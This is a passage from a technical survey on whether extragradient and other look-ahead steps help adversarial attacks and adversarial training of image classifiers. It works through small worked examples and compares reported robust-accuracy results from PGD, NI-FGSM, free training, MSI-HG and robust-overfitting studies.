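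In one dimension, the loss near a maximum $x^*$ is roughly $L(x^*) - \tfrac{c}{2}e^2$, where $e = x - x^*$ is the remaining error and $c$ is the curvature. This is the earlier example of $u^2/2$ with the sign flipped and a general curvature. If $a = \alpha c$ is the step size times the curvature, a plain step multiplies the error by $1 - a$ and an extragradient step multiplies it by the larger factor $1 - a + a^2$. At $a = 0.5$, one extragradient step leaves 75% of the error, while two plain steps, which use the same number of gradient evaluations, leave 25%. Extragradient does no better with other step sizes, because its factor is smallest at $a = 0.5$, while plain ascent with $a = 1$ reaches the maximum in one step.

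The order reverses where the loss curves upward. Near a minimum $x^*$, the loss is roughly $L(x^*) + \tfrac{c}{2}e^2$, where $e$ is the distance from $x^*$, and the attack has to increase $e$. Each update multiplies $e$ by $1 + a$ with plain ascent and by $1 + a + a^2$ with extragradient, or 1.5 and 1.75 at $a = 0.5$, so extragradient climbs faster per update. It is still slower per gradient, because each extragradient update uses two gradients, and two plain steps multiply $e$ by $(1+a)^2$, which is 2.25.

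With many pixels, the extragradient step is approximately

$$x_s + \alpha\nabla L + \alpha^2 H\nabla L,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The vector $H\nabla L$ is also the gradient of $\tfrac12\|\nabla L\|^2$. The look-ahead therefore adds a small push toward places where the loss is steep, and away from maxima, where the gradient vanishes.

### What the sign function changes

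PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. If both extragradient steps also use only signs, the look-ahead changes the result only for colour values whose gradient changes sign between $x_s$ and $\tilde x_s$. If no sign changes, the update ends at the trial point. The attack has then computed two gradients to take one PGD step, while PGD would have used the second gradient to take another step.

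A look-ahead step can do worse than PGD when the gradient changes sign between the current point and the trial point. Suppose a colour value is 103, the loss is highest at 104 and the step is 2. PGD alternates between 103 and 105, each one level from the best value. The extragradient version takes a trial step to 105, where the gradient points down, so it moves from 103 to 101. Its next trial point is 103, where the gradient points up, so it returns to 103. It therefore alternates between one and three levels from the best value. In one dimension, the sign function also removes the extragradient method's advantage near a minimum of the loss, because the gradient keeps the same sign as the attack moves away.

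The look-ahead can help when pixels interact. Take two perturbation entries with a budget of 1, a step of 1 and the loss

$$L(\delta_1, \delta_2) = \delta_1 - 0.1\delta_2 + 0.5\,\delta_1\delta_2.$$

At $(0,0)$ the gradient is $(1, -0.1)$, so PGD moves to $(1, -1)$. The gradient there is $(0.5, 0.4)$, which shows that $\delta_2$ moved in the wrong direction. PGD's second step only brings $\delta_2$ back to 0, where the loss is 1. Extragradient applies the same second gradient from $(0,0)$ and reaches $(1,1)$, where the loss is 1.4, the highest within the budget, while PGD needs a third gradient to reach that point.

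Such corrections would have to be common to pay for themselves. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, tracked a seven-step attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 46.74% after three PGD steps and 43.43% after six. Three extragradient updates cost as many gradients as six PGD steps, so the look-ahead would have to be worth about 3.3 points just to break even. (A three-step attack with its own step size might do somewhat better than 46.74%, which would lower the bar.)

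Dropping the sign function brings the attack closer to the theory but also weakens it. After seven steps, ordinary PGD had pushed 86.9% of the perturbation's entries to the edge of the budget and left a robust accuracy of 43.19%, compared with 59.1% and 44.54% for raw gradients. Input gradients are also very small, and Yang and colleagues searched over raw step sizes from 1 to more than 10,000. They found an improvement that takes less computation than a look-ahead. Their attack adds raw gradients to a stored perturbation that may exceed the budget, and clips it only to compute the next gradient and the final image. This lowered robust accuracy to 42.88% with one gradient per step.

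A literature search found no controlled comparison of extragradient and PGD with equal numbers of gradients. The PGD variant in AutoAttack adds momentum rather than a look-ahead step, so tests of it do not provide this comparison. According to *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), the variant takes a gradient step to an intermediate point and then blends that step with the previous movement, giving the new step a weight of 0.75. It never computes a gradient at the intermediate point.

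### Looking ahead along momentum

Look-ahead steps are common in transfer attacks, where the attacker cannot see the target model. The attacker makes adversarial examples on a substitute model and hopes they also fool the target. I-FGSM, which is PGD without the random start, transfers poorly because its perturbations fit the substitute too closely. MI-FGSM adds momentum, a running sum of past gradients, and steps along the sign of that sum.

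Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, added a look-ahead in the style of Nesterov. Their NI-FGSM repeats

$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde x_s &= x_s + \alpha\mu g_s, \\
g_{s+1} &= \mu g_s + \frac{\nabla_x L(\tilde x_s)}{\|\nabla_x L(\tilde x_s)\|_1}, \\
x_{s+1} &= P\big(x_s + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_{s+1})\big),
\end{aligned}$$

where $g_s$ is the momentum and $\mu$ sets how much of it carries over. The trial step follows old gradients, so each iteration needs only one new one. The optimistic gradient method saves a gradient in the same way, but its update uses only the new gradient, while NI-FGSM adds the new gradient to the old ones. Without the sign and the projection, the NI-FGSM update equals $\tilde x_s$ plus a gradient step, so it continues from the look-ahead point, as Nesterov's original method does.

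The second line divides the new gradient by its 1-norm, so the absolute values of its entries add up to one. On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, with $\mu = 1$ and $\alpha$ equal to 1.6 levels, a trial step using ten accumulated gradients would change the colour values by at most 0.0001 of a level on average, while the update itself changes them by 1.6 levels. Dividing by the mean absolute value instead would make the look-ahead long enough to matter without changing any sign in the momentum.

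Lin and colleagues argued that looking ahead helps an attack escape poor local maxima. With examples made on one ImageNet classifier, NI-FGSM fooled seven models 39.6% of the time on average, against 20.9% for PGD. PGD also lacks momentum, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looking ahead. The comparison with MI-FGSM, which does have momentum, is fairer. Both methods compute one gradient per iteration, and NI-FGSM transferred better at equal numbers of iterations, from 4 to 16.

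In later tests, the look-ahead step changed the success rate by a point or two, and sometimes lowered it. Tao and colleagues made adversarial examples on one network and tried them on seven others. Averaging their per-model results gives a success rate of 30.1% for NI-FGSM and 29.2% for MI-FGSM. When they attacked three networks at once, NI-FGSM did worse than MI-FGSM on all three unseen models, by 0.7 to 2.7 points.

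*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests 27 gradient-based attacks under one protocol, with a budget of 16/255 and ten iterations for the iterative ones. None is labelled extragradient, but several use a second gradient, taken near the current image. The averages below cover 13 models and defences, including the substitute model.

| Attack | Where the gradients come from | Gradients per iteration | Average success | Success on an adversarially trained model |
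|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Current image | 1 | 27.7% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM | Current image, with momentum | 1 | 38.3% | 40.6% |
| NI-FGSM | Look-ahead along momentum | 1 | 40.0% | 40.8% |
| PC-I-FGSM | Current image and look-ahead | 2 or more | 38.3% | 40.7% |
| IE-FGSM | Current image and look-ahead | 2 | 43.1% | 40.6% |
| RAP | Nearby image with a lower loss | 2 or more | 53.6% | 42.9% |

Momentum accounts for 10.6 of the 12.3 points between I-FGSM and NI-FGSM, and the look-ahead for the other 1.7. On the adversarially trained model, the look-ahead adds only 0.2 points. This result is more relevant to adversarial training, although the attacks were computed without access to that model's gradients. On the substitute, all six attacks succeeded at least 99.6% of the time, so their success rates there are too close to distinguish them.

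The simplest form of PC-I-FGSM is the attack that most closely resembles extragradient. *Adversarial Attack Based on Prediction-Correction* (Wan and Huang, 2023) treats an attack as the numerical solution of a differential equation and uses a predictor-corrector scheme. In the simplest form, each step computes a gradient at the current image, takes a signed trial step, computes a second gradient there, and then moves from the current image along the sign of the sum of the two normalised gradients. Apart from the normalisation and the sign, this is Heun's method. The second gradient reverses the direction in which a colour value moves only if it has the opposite sign to the first and is larger in magnitude after normalisation, whereas in signed extragradient the second gradient alone determines the direction. With $K$ trial points, a step requires $K + 1$ gradients. In the benchmark by Wang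 and colleagues, PC-I-FGSM only matches MI-FGSM, which uses one gradient per step.

IE-FGSM also averages the two gradients and does better, as it did in both of the tests by Tao and colleagues, but it computes twice as many gradients as NI-FGSM. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) averages gradients at several points along the previous direction. That attack scored an average of 54.7% in the benchmark, again with more computation per iteration.

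RAP takes its look-ahead step in the opposite direction, first finding a small change that lowers the loss. It computes the gradient there and applies it from the current image. This favours flat maxima, which are more likely to transfer to another model, whereas the extragradient term favours steep regions. RAP's score suggests that when a second gradient improves transfer, the extragradient mechanism is not always the reason.

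### When the attack is itself a game

The argument against a look-ahead fails if the attacker faces an opponent that adapts. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, set up such a game for an attacker who cannot even query the target. The attacker knows only what kind of model it is, such as its architecture, and has similar training data. A generator network $g$ turns an image $x$, its label $y$ and random noise $z$ into an adversarial example within the budget, while a classifier $f$ learns to label those examples correctly:

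$$\max_g \min_f \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(g(x,y,z)),\,y)\big].$$

The generator keeps its weights from batch to batch, unlike PGD, which starts each perturbation from scratch. After training, the generator can attack an unseen model without further optimisation.

Choosing perturbations at random makes the problem easier to analyze, because the average loss is linear in the probabilities of the different perturbations, even though the loss is not concave in a single perturbation. Bose and colleagues use this to prove that an equilibrium exists if the generator can produce any distribution within the budget and the possible classifiers form a convex set. Linear classifiers on fixed features meet the second condition, but neural networks of a fixed size do not. Bose and colleagues leave convergence for neural networks as an open question.

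Bose and colleagues trained both networks with ExtraAdam, which Gidel and colleagues had proposed for GANs. Gidel and Hugo Berard worked on both papers. Bose and colleagues note that equilibria are stationary points of gradient descent-ascent, which gives some reason to hope that a gradient method will find one. But they do not explain why they chose ExtraAdam over another optimiser, and they report no comparison.

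With a ResNet-18 as the known model, the attack caused error rates of 80% to 97% on five CIFAR-10 architectures, while the best of the older transfer attacks caused 74% to 90%. It was much less effective against a public adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, raising the error rate from 12.9% to 21.6%, compared with 17.2% for the best older attack.

These gains could come from the game, the generator or the optimiser. The training schedule also weakens the case for the look-ahead. The generator could take up to 20 updates on the same batch before each classifier update, stopping early if it fooled the classifier. The classifier stayed fixed during those updates, so the generator was again solving an ordinary maximisation problem.

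## Extragradient and implicit steps in adversarial training

In the game $uv$, the players circle because each reacts gradually to the other's last position. In standard adversarial training, the attacker instead starts a new search for a perturbation before every weight update. If that search finds the worst perturbation, training becomes ordinary minimisation of one function of the weights.

### Danskin's theorem

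The function in question is the worst-case loss,

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

If $L$ is smooth in the weights, Danskin's theorem gives the slope of $\phi$ in any direction $d$:

$$\phi'(\theta; d) = \max_{\delta \in S(\theta)} \langle \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y),\, d\rangle,$$

where $S(\theta)$ is the set of worst perturbations. If there is only one, $\delta^*$, then $\phi$ has a gradient, and it equals $\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$. The worst perturbation changes with the weights, but this has no first-order effect, because a small shift in a perturbation that is already optimal gains the attacker almost nothing.

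A small game shows what solving the inner problem does:

$$\min_w \max_{-e \le d \le e} wd.$$

Without the limit on $d$, this is the game on which simultaneous GDA diverges. With the limit, the best $d$ is $e$ when $w$ is positive and $-e$ when $w$ is negative, so the minimiser has to minimise $e|w|$. With $e = 0.5$, a step size of 0.1 and a start at $w = 1$, gradient descent lowers $w$ by 0.05 per step, reaches zero after 20 steps and then stays within 0.05 of it. It can keep crossing zero because the slope of $e|w|$ doesn't shrink near the minimum, but a smaller step size makes these oscillations smaller.

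Extragradient doesn't remove the hops either. From $w = 0.02$, gradient descent alternates between $0.02$ and $-0.03$. An extragradient trial step also lands on $-0.03$, where the gradient has the opposite sign, so the update moves $w$ from $0.02$ to $0.07$. The next update returns it to $0.02$. Extragradient computes twice as many gradients and leaves $w$ farther from zero on average.

Step sizes can also cause problems in regression, even when the attack is exact. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studied linear regression with a 2-norm budget, where the attacker adds $\epsilon\|\theta\|$ to the size of each prediction error. For data from a single Gaussian class, no constant learning rate guarantees that SGD moves steadily toward the best weights, unlike in ordinary regression without label noise. One difference is that attacked examples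 still have a positive loss at the best weights, so their individual gradients don't vanish there. Sabelli analyses a learning rate that changes during training as a remedy.

### Ties, weak attacks and refitting

Danskin's theorem takes a maximum over all the worst perturbations, which matters when several tie. Mądry and colleagues had inferred from it that the gradient at any one of them gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, found a counterexample. A simple case of the same kind is

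$$L = \delta\theta_1 + \tfrac12\theta_2, \qquad -1 \le \delta \le 1,$$

for which $\phi = |\theta_1| + \tfrac12\theta_2$. At $\theta = (0,0)$ every $\delta$ ties. The gradient at $\delta = 1$ is $(1, 0.5)$, and a step against it leads to $(-\eta, -0.5\eta)$, where $\phi$ has risen from 0 to $0.75\eta$. This happens however small the step is. Averaging the gradients at $\delta = 1$ and $\delta = -1$ gives $(0, 0.5)$, and a step against that lowers $\phi$.

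An extragradient step fails here as well. The worst perturbation at the trial point is $\delta = -1$, so the update moves to $(\eta, -0.5\eta)$, where $\phi$ is again $0.75\eta$. Heun's method would succeed because it averages the two gradients.

As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, the best direction depends on all the worst perturbations. Danskin's Descent Direction, a method by Latorre and colleagues, approximates this direction from a finite number of those perturbations. On CIFAR-10, it raised robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. However, PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why.

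Even without ties, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to PGD's approximate maximum, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem for nonsmooth losses and warns that a suboptimal perturbation can produce a useless direction. For example, in the game $wd$, a search that stops at $d = 0$ gives the weight a gradient of zero, so training stalls.

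In *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021) drop the assumption of a perfect attacker. Their algorithm trains the minimiser against the procedure the attacker actually runs, such as several steps of gradient ascent. They prove that the algorithm makes steady progress and so has no limit cycles. The proof requires the attacker's procedure to be smooth, which rules out the sign function used in PGD.

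A very short search can fail for reasons that have little to do with circling. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) studied catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on single-step attacks suddenly loses nearly all its accuracy against PGD while its accuracy against FGSM climbs. They found that examples with large input gradients were the most likely to cause it. In those examples, the loss came to peak in the middle of the allowed range, so an attack that jumps to the edge misses the peak.

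Training can also fail when the weights move too far between attacks. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) analysed a linear classifier that refits completely to each set of adversarial examples. Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in one class and $-0.01$ in the other, and the attack can shift it by up to 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attack swaps the signs of the two averages, and refitting makes the weight negative. The attack then moves the averages to 0.03 and $-0.03$, and refitting makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that with enough such features and strong enough regularisation, the weights never converge.

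In Balcan and colleagues' test on artificial data with 2,000 features, the alternating method scored 100% on clean inputs and 0% under attack. Minimising the worst-case loss directly scored 70% on both. On a task of telling handwritten zeros from ones, the two methods had similar robust accuracy when the weights took one gradient step per attack. With two steps, the alternating method's robust accuracy fell by 10%, and with three by almost 20%. Danskin's theorem predicts the match at one step, though Balcan and colleagues call it surprising. If the attack is exact and the weights take one step, both methods follow the same gradient. Standard adversarial training takes one weight step per attack, so it avoids this particular cycle without look-ahead.

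### Carried-over perturbations and "free" training

The iterates can circle again if the perturbation is carried over from one weight update to the next. In the game $wd$, suppose the attacker starts from its previous $d$, takes one gradient step and clips the result to the budget. The table shows the results starting from $(w, d) = (1, 0)$, with $e = 0.5$ and a step size of 0.1 for $w$.

| How $d$ moves | Gradient points per update | Long-run behaviour of $w$ |
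|---|---|---|
| Solves the inner problem each time | 1 | Within 0.05 of zero |
| One gradient step of 0.1, carried over | 1 | Swings between about −0.54 and 0.54 |
| One signed step of 0.5, carried over | 1 | Loops within 0.1 of zero |
| Projected extragradient, both steps 0.1 | 2 | Converges to zero |

Clipping prevents the gradient method from diverging, but $w$ ends up on a cycle about as wide as the budget allows. Extragradient converges because this game is convex-concave and the budget is a convex set, but it takes about 500 updates before $w$ stays within 0.05 of zero, while solving the inner problem takes about 20. A longer step for the perturbation would make extragradient much faster.

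The signed-step row is closest to real training. A signed step as large as the budget can move the perturbation from one edge of the budget to the other in two updates, so the attack never lags far behind the model and the loop stays small.

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used this kind of update on networks. One backward pass through a network can produce the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the input together. PGD training uses only the input gradient in its attack steps and only the weight gradient in its training step. "Free" training uses both every time:

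1. Compute both gradients at the current weights and perturbed batch.
2. Take an SGD step on the weights.
3. Add $\epsilon$ times the sign of the input gradient to the perturbation, and clip it to the budget.
4. Repeat on the same batch until it has had $m$ updates, then move on.

Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the total computation at the level of ordinary training. Each batch starts from the perturbations computed for the previous batch, even though the images are different.

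Apart from the sign and the clipping, this is simultaneous GDA, the method extragradient was designed to improve on. If circling were a serious problem in adversarial training, free training should suffer from it. Yet it did about as well as PGD training with seven attack steps:

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD-20 | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, $m = 2$ | 91.45% | 33.92% | 69.20% | 15.37% |
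| Free, $m = 8$ | 85.96% | 46.82% | 62.13% | 25.88% |
| Free, $m = 10$ | 83.94% | 46.31% | 59.27% | 25.15% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.25% | 45.84% | 59.87% | 22.76% |

On CIFAR-10, free training with $m = 8$ took 785 minutes, compared with 5,418 minutes for PGD training. Free training was about as robust as PGD training to a 100-step CW attack, with accuracies of 46.60% and 46.52% respectively. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, free training reached 40% accuracy against PGD attacks in about two days on four GPUs.

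These results don't rule out circling. The players update against each other only $m$ times before the batch changes, which may be too few for a cycle to develop, and Shafahi and colleagues didn't measure rotation. But the results limit how much correcting any circling could help. Huang and colleagues also report that later single-step methods, which don't use a look-ahead on the weights, did better than free training.

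### A joint extragradient update

An extragradient method for the whole game would treat the weights and perturbations as one point. Leaving out the sign function, the trial step on a batch is

$$\tilde\theta = \theta - \eta\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta), \qquad \tilde\delta = P\big(\delta + \alpha\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta)\big),$$

and the update is

$$\theta^+ = \theta - \eta\nabla_\theta L(\tilde\theta, x+\tilde\delta), \qquad \delta^+ = P\big(\delta + \alpha\nabla_\delta L(\tilde\theta, x+\tilde\delta)\big).$$

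Each line needs one forward and one backward pass, since a single backward pass gives both gradients. The joint update therefore takes two forward-backward passes, compared with one for an update in free training and eight for an update in PGD training with seven attack steps.

The changing set of perturbations is a bigger obstacle to extragradient in adversarial training than the extra computation. In the game $uv$, the same two variables meet at every update, so each player benefits from anticipating the other's next move. In adversarial training, every image has its own perturbation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and therefore about 154 million perturbation values. With batches of 128, each image is used once every 391 weight updates. The look-ahead adjusts the weights to where the current perturbations are heading, but the next update uses other images, and the weights change hundreds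 of times before the same images return.

Each step updates only some of the perturbations, so Huang and colleagues describe the attacker's side as block coordinate ascent and say that standard descent-ascent is the wrong model for it. Their method stores each image's perturbation and takes one signed step from it in the next epoch, so each perturbation builds on the previous one. Random cropping and flipping complicate this because the stored perturbation has to stay aligned with its image.

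Replaying batches is another way to update the model and the perturbations together. Four joint extragradient updates on a batch would take eight passes, as many as free training with $m = 8$. Comparing the two would nearly isolate the effect of the look-ahead, because both methods would otherwise use the same data, replays and carried-over perturbations.

### Semi-implicit hybrid gradient methods

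Kim and Seo (2022), in *Semi-Implicit Hybrid Gradient Methods with Application to Adversarial Robustness*, designed a method for this game that corrects each player differently. Let $g_k$ be the weight gradient at $(\theta_k, \delta_k)$. With the setting used in their experiments, the basic version is

$$\begin{aligned}
\theta_{k+1} &= \theta_k - \sigma\big(g_k + (g_k - g_{k-1})\big), \\
\delta_{k+1} &= P\big(\delta_k + \tau\nabla_\delta L(\theta_{k+1}, \delta_{k+1})\big).
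\end{aligned}$$

The weight step extrapolates from the last two gradients, as the optimistic gradient method does. The perturbation step is a proximal point step, which looks for a perturbation within the budget that raises

$$L(\theta_{k+1}, \delta) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\|\delta - \delta_k\|^2,$$

so the attacker searches hard but pays for moving away from its previous perturbation.

On $uv$ with both step sizes equal to $\eta < 1$, the squared distance to the origin shrinks in the long run by a factor of $1 - \eta^2$ per update. This is slightly faster than extragradient's $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$, and each update needs one gradient per player instead of two. Without the correction $g_k - g_{k-1}$, the method would be alternating GDA, which circles forever on this game. Correcting only the minimiser is enough here because the maximiser's step already uses the new $\theta_{k+1}$.

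The version for $n$ training examples updates one randomly chosen perturbation at a time. It multiplies the resulting change in the weight gradient by $n$ to estimate the effect of updating every perturbation. This addresses the problem that each image has its own perturbation. But every weight update uses the gradient over the whole training set, so on CIFAR-10 the method would process 50,000 images for each perturbation it updates.

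Kim and Seo prove that if the gradients are Lipschitz and the weak Minty condition holds, the average squared size of the game vector field, adjusted for the constraints, falls like $1/K$ after $K$ updates. The weak Minty condition lets the field point away from the solution by an amount $\rho$. In their simplified statement, $\rho$ must be below $1/(96L)$ for the basic version, a much stricter limit than those for EG+. The limit shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of examples $n$ grows, so with many examples the condition is almost as strict as the ordinary Minty condition.

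Two earlier methods for adversarial training, Dynamic Adversarial Training (DAT) and You Only Propagate Once (YOPO), have a rate of $1/\sqrt K$. DAT adjusts the number of attack steps to how close the search is to a stationary point, and YOPO saves computation by exploiting the layered structure of the network. Their rates aren't directly comparable with Kim and Seo's because the assumptions differ. The DAT and YOPO analyses assume that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation near the solution, but they allow noisy weight gradients. Kim and Seo drop the concavity assumption but require exact weight gradients, which makes each of their $K$ updates take far more computation. They acknowledge that networks generally violate their smoothness assumption, and they give only indirect reasons to expect the weak Minty condition to hold.

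The practical version, MSI-HG, departs from the theory in several ways:

- The weight step uses minibatches, so $g_k$ and $g_{k-1}$ come from different images. Their difference partly reflects the change of batch, and if the noise in the two is independent, the extrapolated gradient has five times the variance of a single one.
- The attack replaces the quadratic penalty with a hard limit, which keeps every value within $\tau$ of the stored perturbation as well as within the budget.
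- It solves this problem approximately with two to ten signed PGD steps, starting from the stored perturbation plus random noise.

Two perturbations within the budget can differ by at most $2\epsilon$ in any value, so the extra limit disappears as $\tau$ approaches $2\epsilon$, and the attack becomes PGD with a noisy start.

Kim and Seo compared MSI-HG with 10-step PGD training, DAT and YOPO on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, averaged over five runs. The exception is YOPO on CIFAR-10, for which they reused published figures. The strong attack is PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

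| Method | MNIST PGD-20 | MNIST strong attack | SVHN strong attack | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD-20 | CIFAR-10 strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 54.24% | 44.30% | 66.40% | 76.19% | 46.35% | 45.84% |
| DAT | 16.73% | 10.00% | 61.04% | 67.93% | 34.72% | 34.18% |
| YOPO | 24.92% | 14.63% | 44.71% | 83.99% | 44.72% | not given |
| MSI-HG | 62.34% | 44.51% | 67.86% | 82.04% | 48.91% | 48.27% |

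The largest gain, eight points on MNIST under PGD-20, almost disappears under the stronger attack. The gains of 1.5 points on SVHN and 2.4 on CIFAR-10 persist, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rises by nearly six points. MSI-HG also trained faster. On CIFAR-10 it did better after 15 epochs than PGD training did after 30, with no more attack steps per batch. Kim and Seo didn't report results under AutoAttack.

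Kim and Seo chose their baselines because each has some convergence guarantee, and plain extragradient wasn't among them. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of the extrapolated weight step from the effects of the stored perturbations and the limit on their movement. Kim and Seo credit the faster convergence to the stored perturbations, because these make the extrapolation possible. But a stored perturbation is also a better starting point for an attack than random noise, so it would help even if the weights took ordinary steps.

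### Extragradient on a small adversarial problem

Luo and colleagues ran a joint extragradient method on a very small adversarial training problem. They trained a logistic regression model to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements, with a separate perturbation for each patient. They compared extragradient with RAMPAGE+, their randomised alternative, in 100 trials of 1,000 updates each.

Extragradient converged with a step size of 1.41. At 1.42 it became unstable, and the size of $F$ levelled off at a relatively large value. RAMPAGE+ converged at both 1.42 and 2.23. A step of 2.23 is 58% longer than extragradient's longest stable step, but each RAMPAGE+ update uses one more gradient than extragradient, so the advantage per gradient is only about 5%.

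All 100 trials started from zero, and extragradient involves no randomness, so its 100 runs were identical. The repetition therefore measures only how much RAMPAGE+ varies. The experiment didn't include plain gradient descent-ascent, and it measured the size of $F$ rather than accuracy under attack, so it can't show whether extragradient trains a more robust classifier than plain gradient steps.

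The attacker in this problem also differs from the one in image training. It has no budget and instead pays a quadratic penalty for large perturbations. With the loss and penalty on the same scale, the attacker maximises, for one patient with label $y = \pm1$,

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-y\theta^\top(x+\delta)}\big) - \frac\gamma2\|\delta\|^2.$$

At the maximum, $\delta = -(yp/\gamma)\theta$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label for the perturbed input. The attacker barely moves an example that the model classifies correctly with confidence. Under an infinity-norm budget, the best attack on the same linear model is $-y\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\theta)$, which moves every measurement with a nonzero weight by the full $\epsilon$, regardless of the model's confidence.

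The penalty can also make the problem concave for the attacker and convex for the model, the setting in which extragradient has guarantees. Logistic loss is convex in the perturbation, so monotonicity fails when the attacker has a fixed budget instead. The penalty subtracts $\gamma$ from the curvature in every direction, while the loss adds at most $\|\theta\|^2/4$, so both conditions hold as long as $\|\theta\| \le 2\sqrt\gamma$. Neither holds for a deep network attacked within a fixed budget.

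A brief literature search found no controlled comparison of joint extragradient with PGD training or free training on a deep network. One may exist, but the published tests described here do not measure how a joint look-ahead affects robust accuracy.

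## Why training might need less certain adversarial inputs

The look-ahead steps described so far are meant to help training converge. EDAC targets robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls even while the loss on adversarial training examples keeps improving, so better convergence would not solve it.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 against PGD with a budget of 8/255, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. This rarely happens in ordinary training, where people often train for as long as they can.

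The same decline appeared on every data set tested. In the table, the infinity-norm budget is 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet) and the 2-norm budget is 128/255 (76/255 for ImageNet).

| Data set | Best, infinity norm | Final, infinity norm | Best, 2-norm | Final, 2-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 43.2% | 37.5% |
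| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. With the same architecture and the same 20-step PGD attack, the best checkpoint of plain adversarial training reached 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% published for TRADES. The TRADES figure also came from an early checkpoint, and when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. Choosing a checkpoint by its test accuracy can slightly inflate the result, but it made little difference here. On a smaller network, a checkpoint chosen with 1,000 held-out training images reached 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best one on the test set.

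Standard methods for reducing overfitting did worse than stopping early. At the end of training, penalties on the weights gave 45% to 47% on the smaller network, and two kinds of data augmentation gave about 51%. Only extra data helped much. Adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier, combined with early stopping, gave 59.8%. Early stopping already recovers most of what the last checkpoint loses, so a new training method has to beat the best checkpoint of plain adversarial training.

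### Explanations of robust overfitting

Several explanations concern the labels. Adversarial training changes an image but keeps its original label, with all the probability on one class. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) argues that this amounts to label noise. If a perturbation makes an image ambiguous enough that its true label would be a different class 10% of the time, training on the original label alone is like training with 10% of the labels wrong.

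In one experiment, 5,000 training images were perturbed once, and a network was then trained on them in the ordinary way. The network overfitted when the perturbations were large, such as 16/255. Random Gaussian noise did not cause overfitting even at 80/255, so changing the images is not enough by itself.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, also attribute robust overfitting to the labels. Adversarial versions of images near the boundary between two classes should get low-confidence predictions, but training pushes the network toward complete confidence. Networks have ample capacity to memorise such labels. Even when every label was random, TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on adversarial training examples, although PGD training failed to converge. Penalising overconfident predictions removed most of the robust overfitting.

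Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, instead attribute overfitting to an imbalance between the network and the attacker. In their experiments, robust accuracy stayed roughly level with a constant learning rate, but overfitting followed whenever they cut the rate. They argue that smaller steps let the network memorise fragile patterns in the training perturbations, which gives it an advantage over the attacker. To check this, they saved adversarial examples that had fooled the network at epoch 60. Without a cut in the learning rate, later checkpoints still classified fewer than 25% of them correctly. After a cut, the network classified most of them correctly, but robust accuracy on test images fell.

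The memorised patterns are harmful because the network associates them with the wrong class. Suppose an attacker adds faint cat-like patterns to a training image of a dog, and the network learns to label the result "dog". It may then treat those patterns as evidence for a dog, so an attacker can make it label a test image of a cat "dog" by strengthening patterns the cat already has. If this explanation is right, the more often dogs are mistaken for cats in training, the more often cats should be mistaken for dogs in testing. Wang and colleagues found this correlation after the learning rate was cut, and almost none without a cut.

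Extragradient corrects rotation in the players' updates, which is a different problem from an imbalance between the players. Wang and colleagues restore the balance by strengthening the attack or by limiting how closely the network can fit the training examples, and neither remedy needs a look-ahead step.

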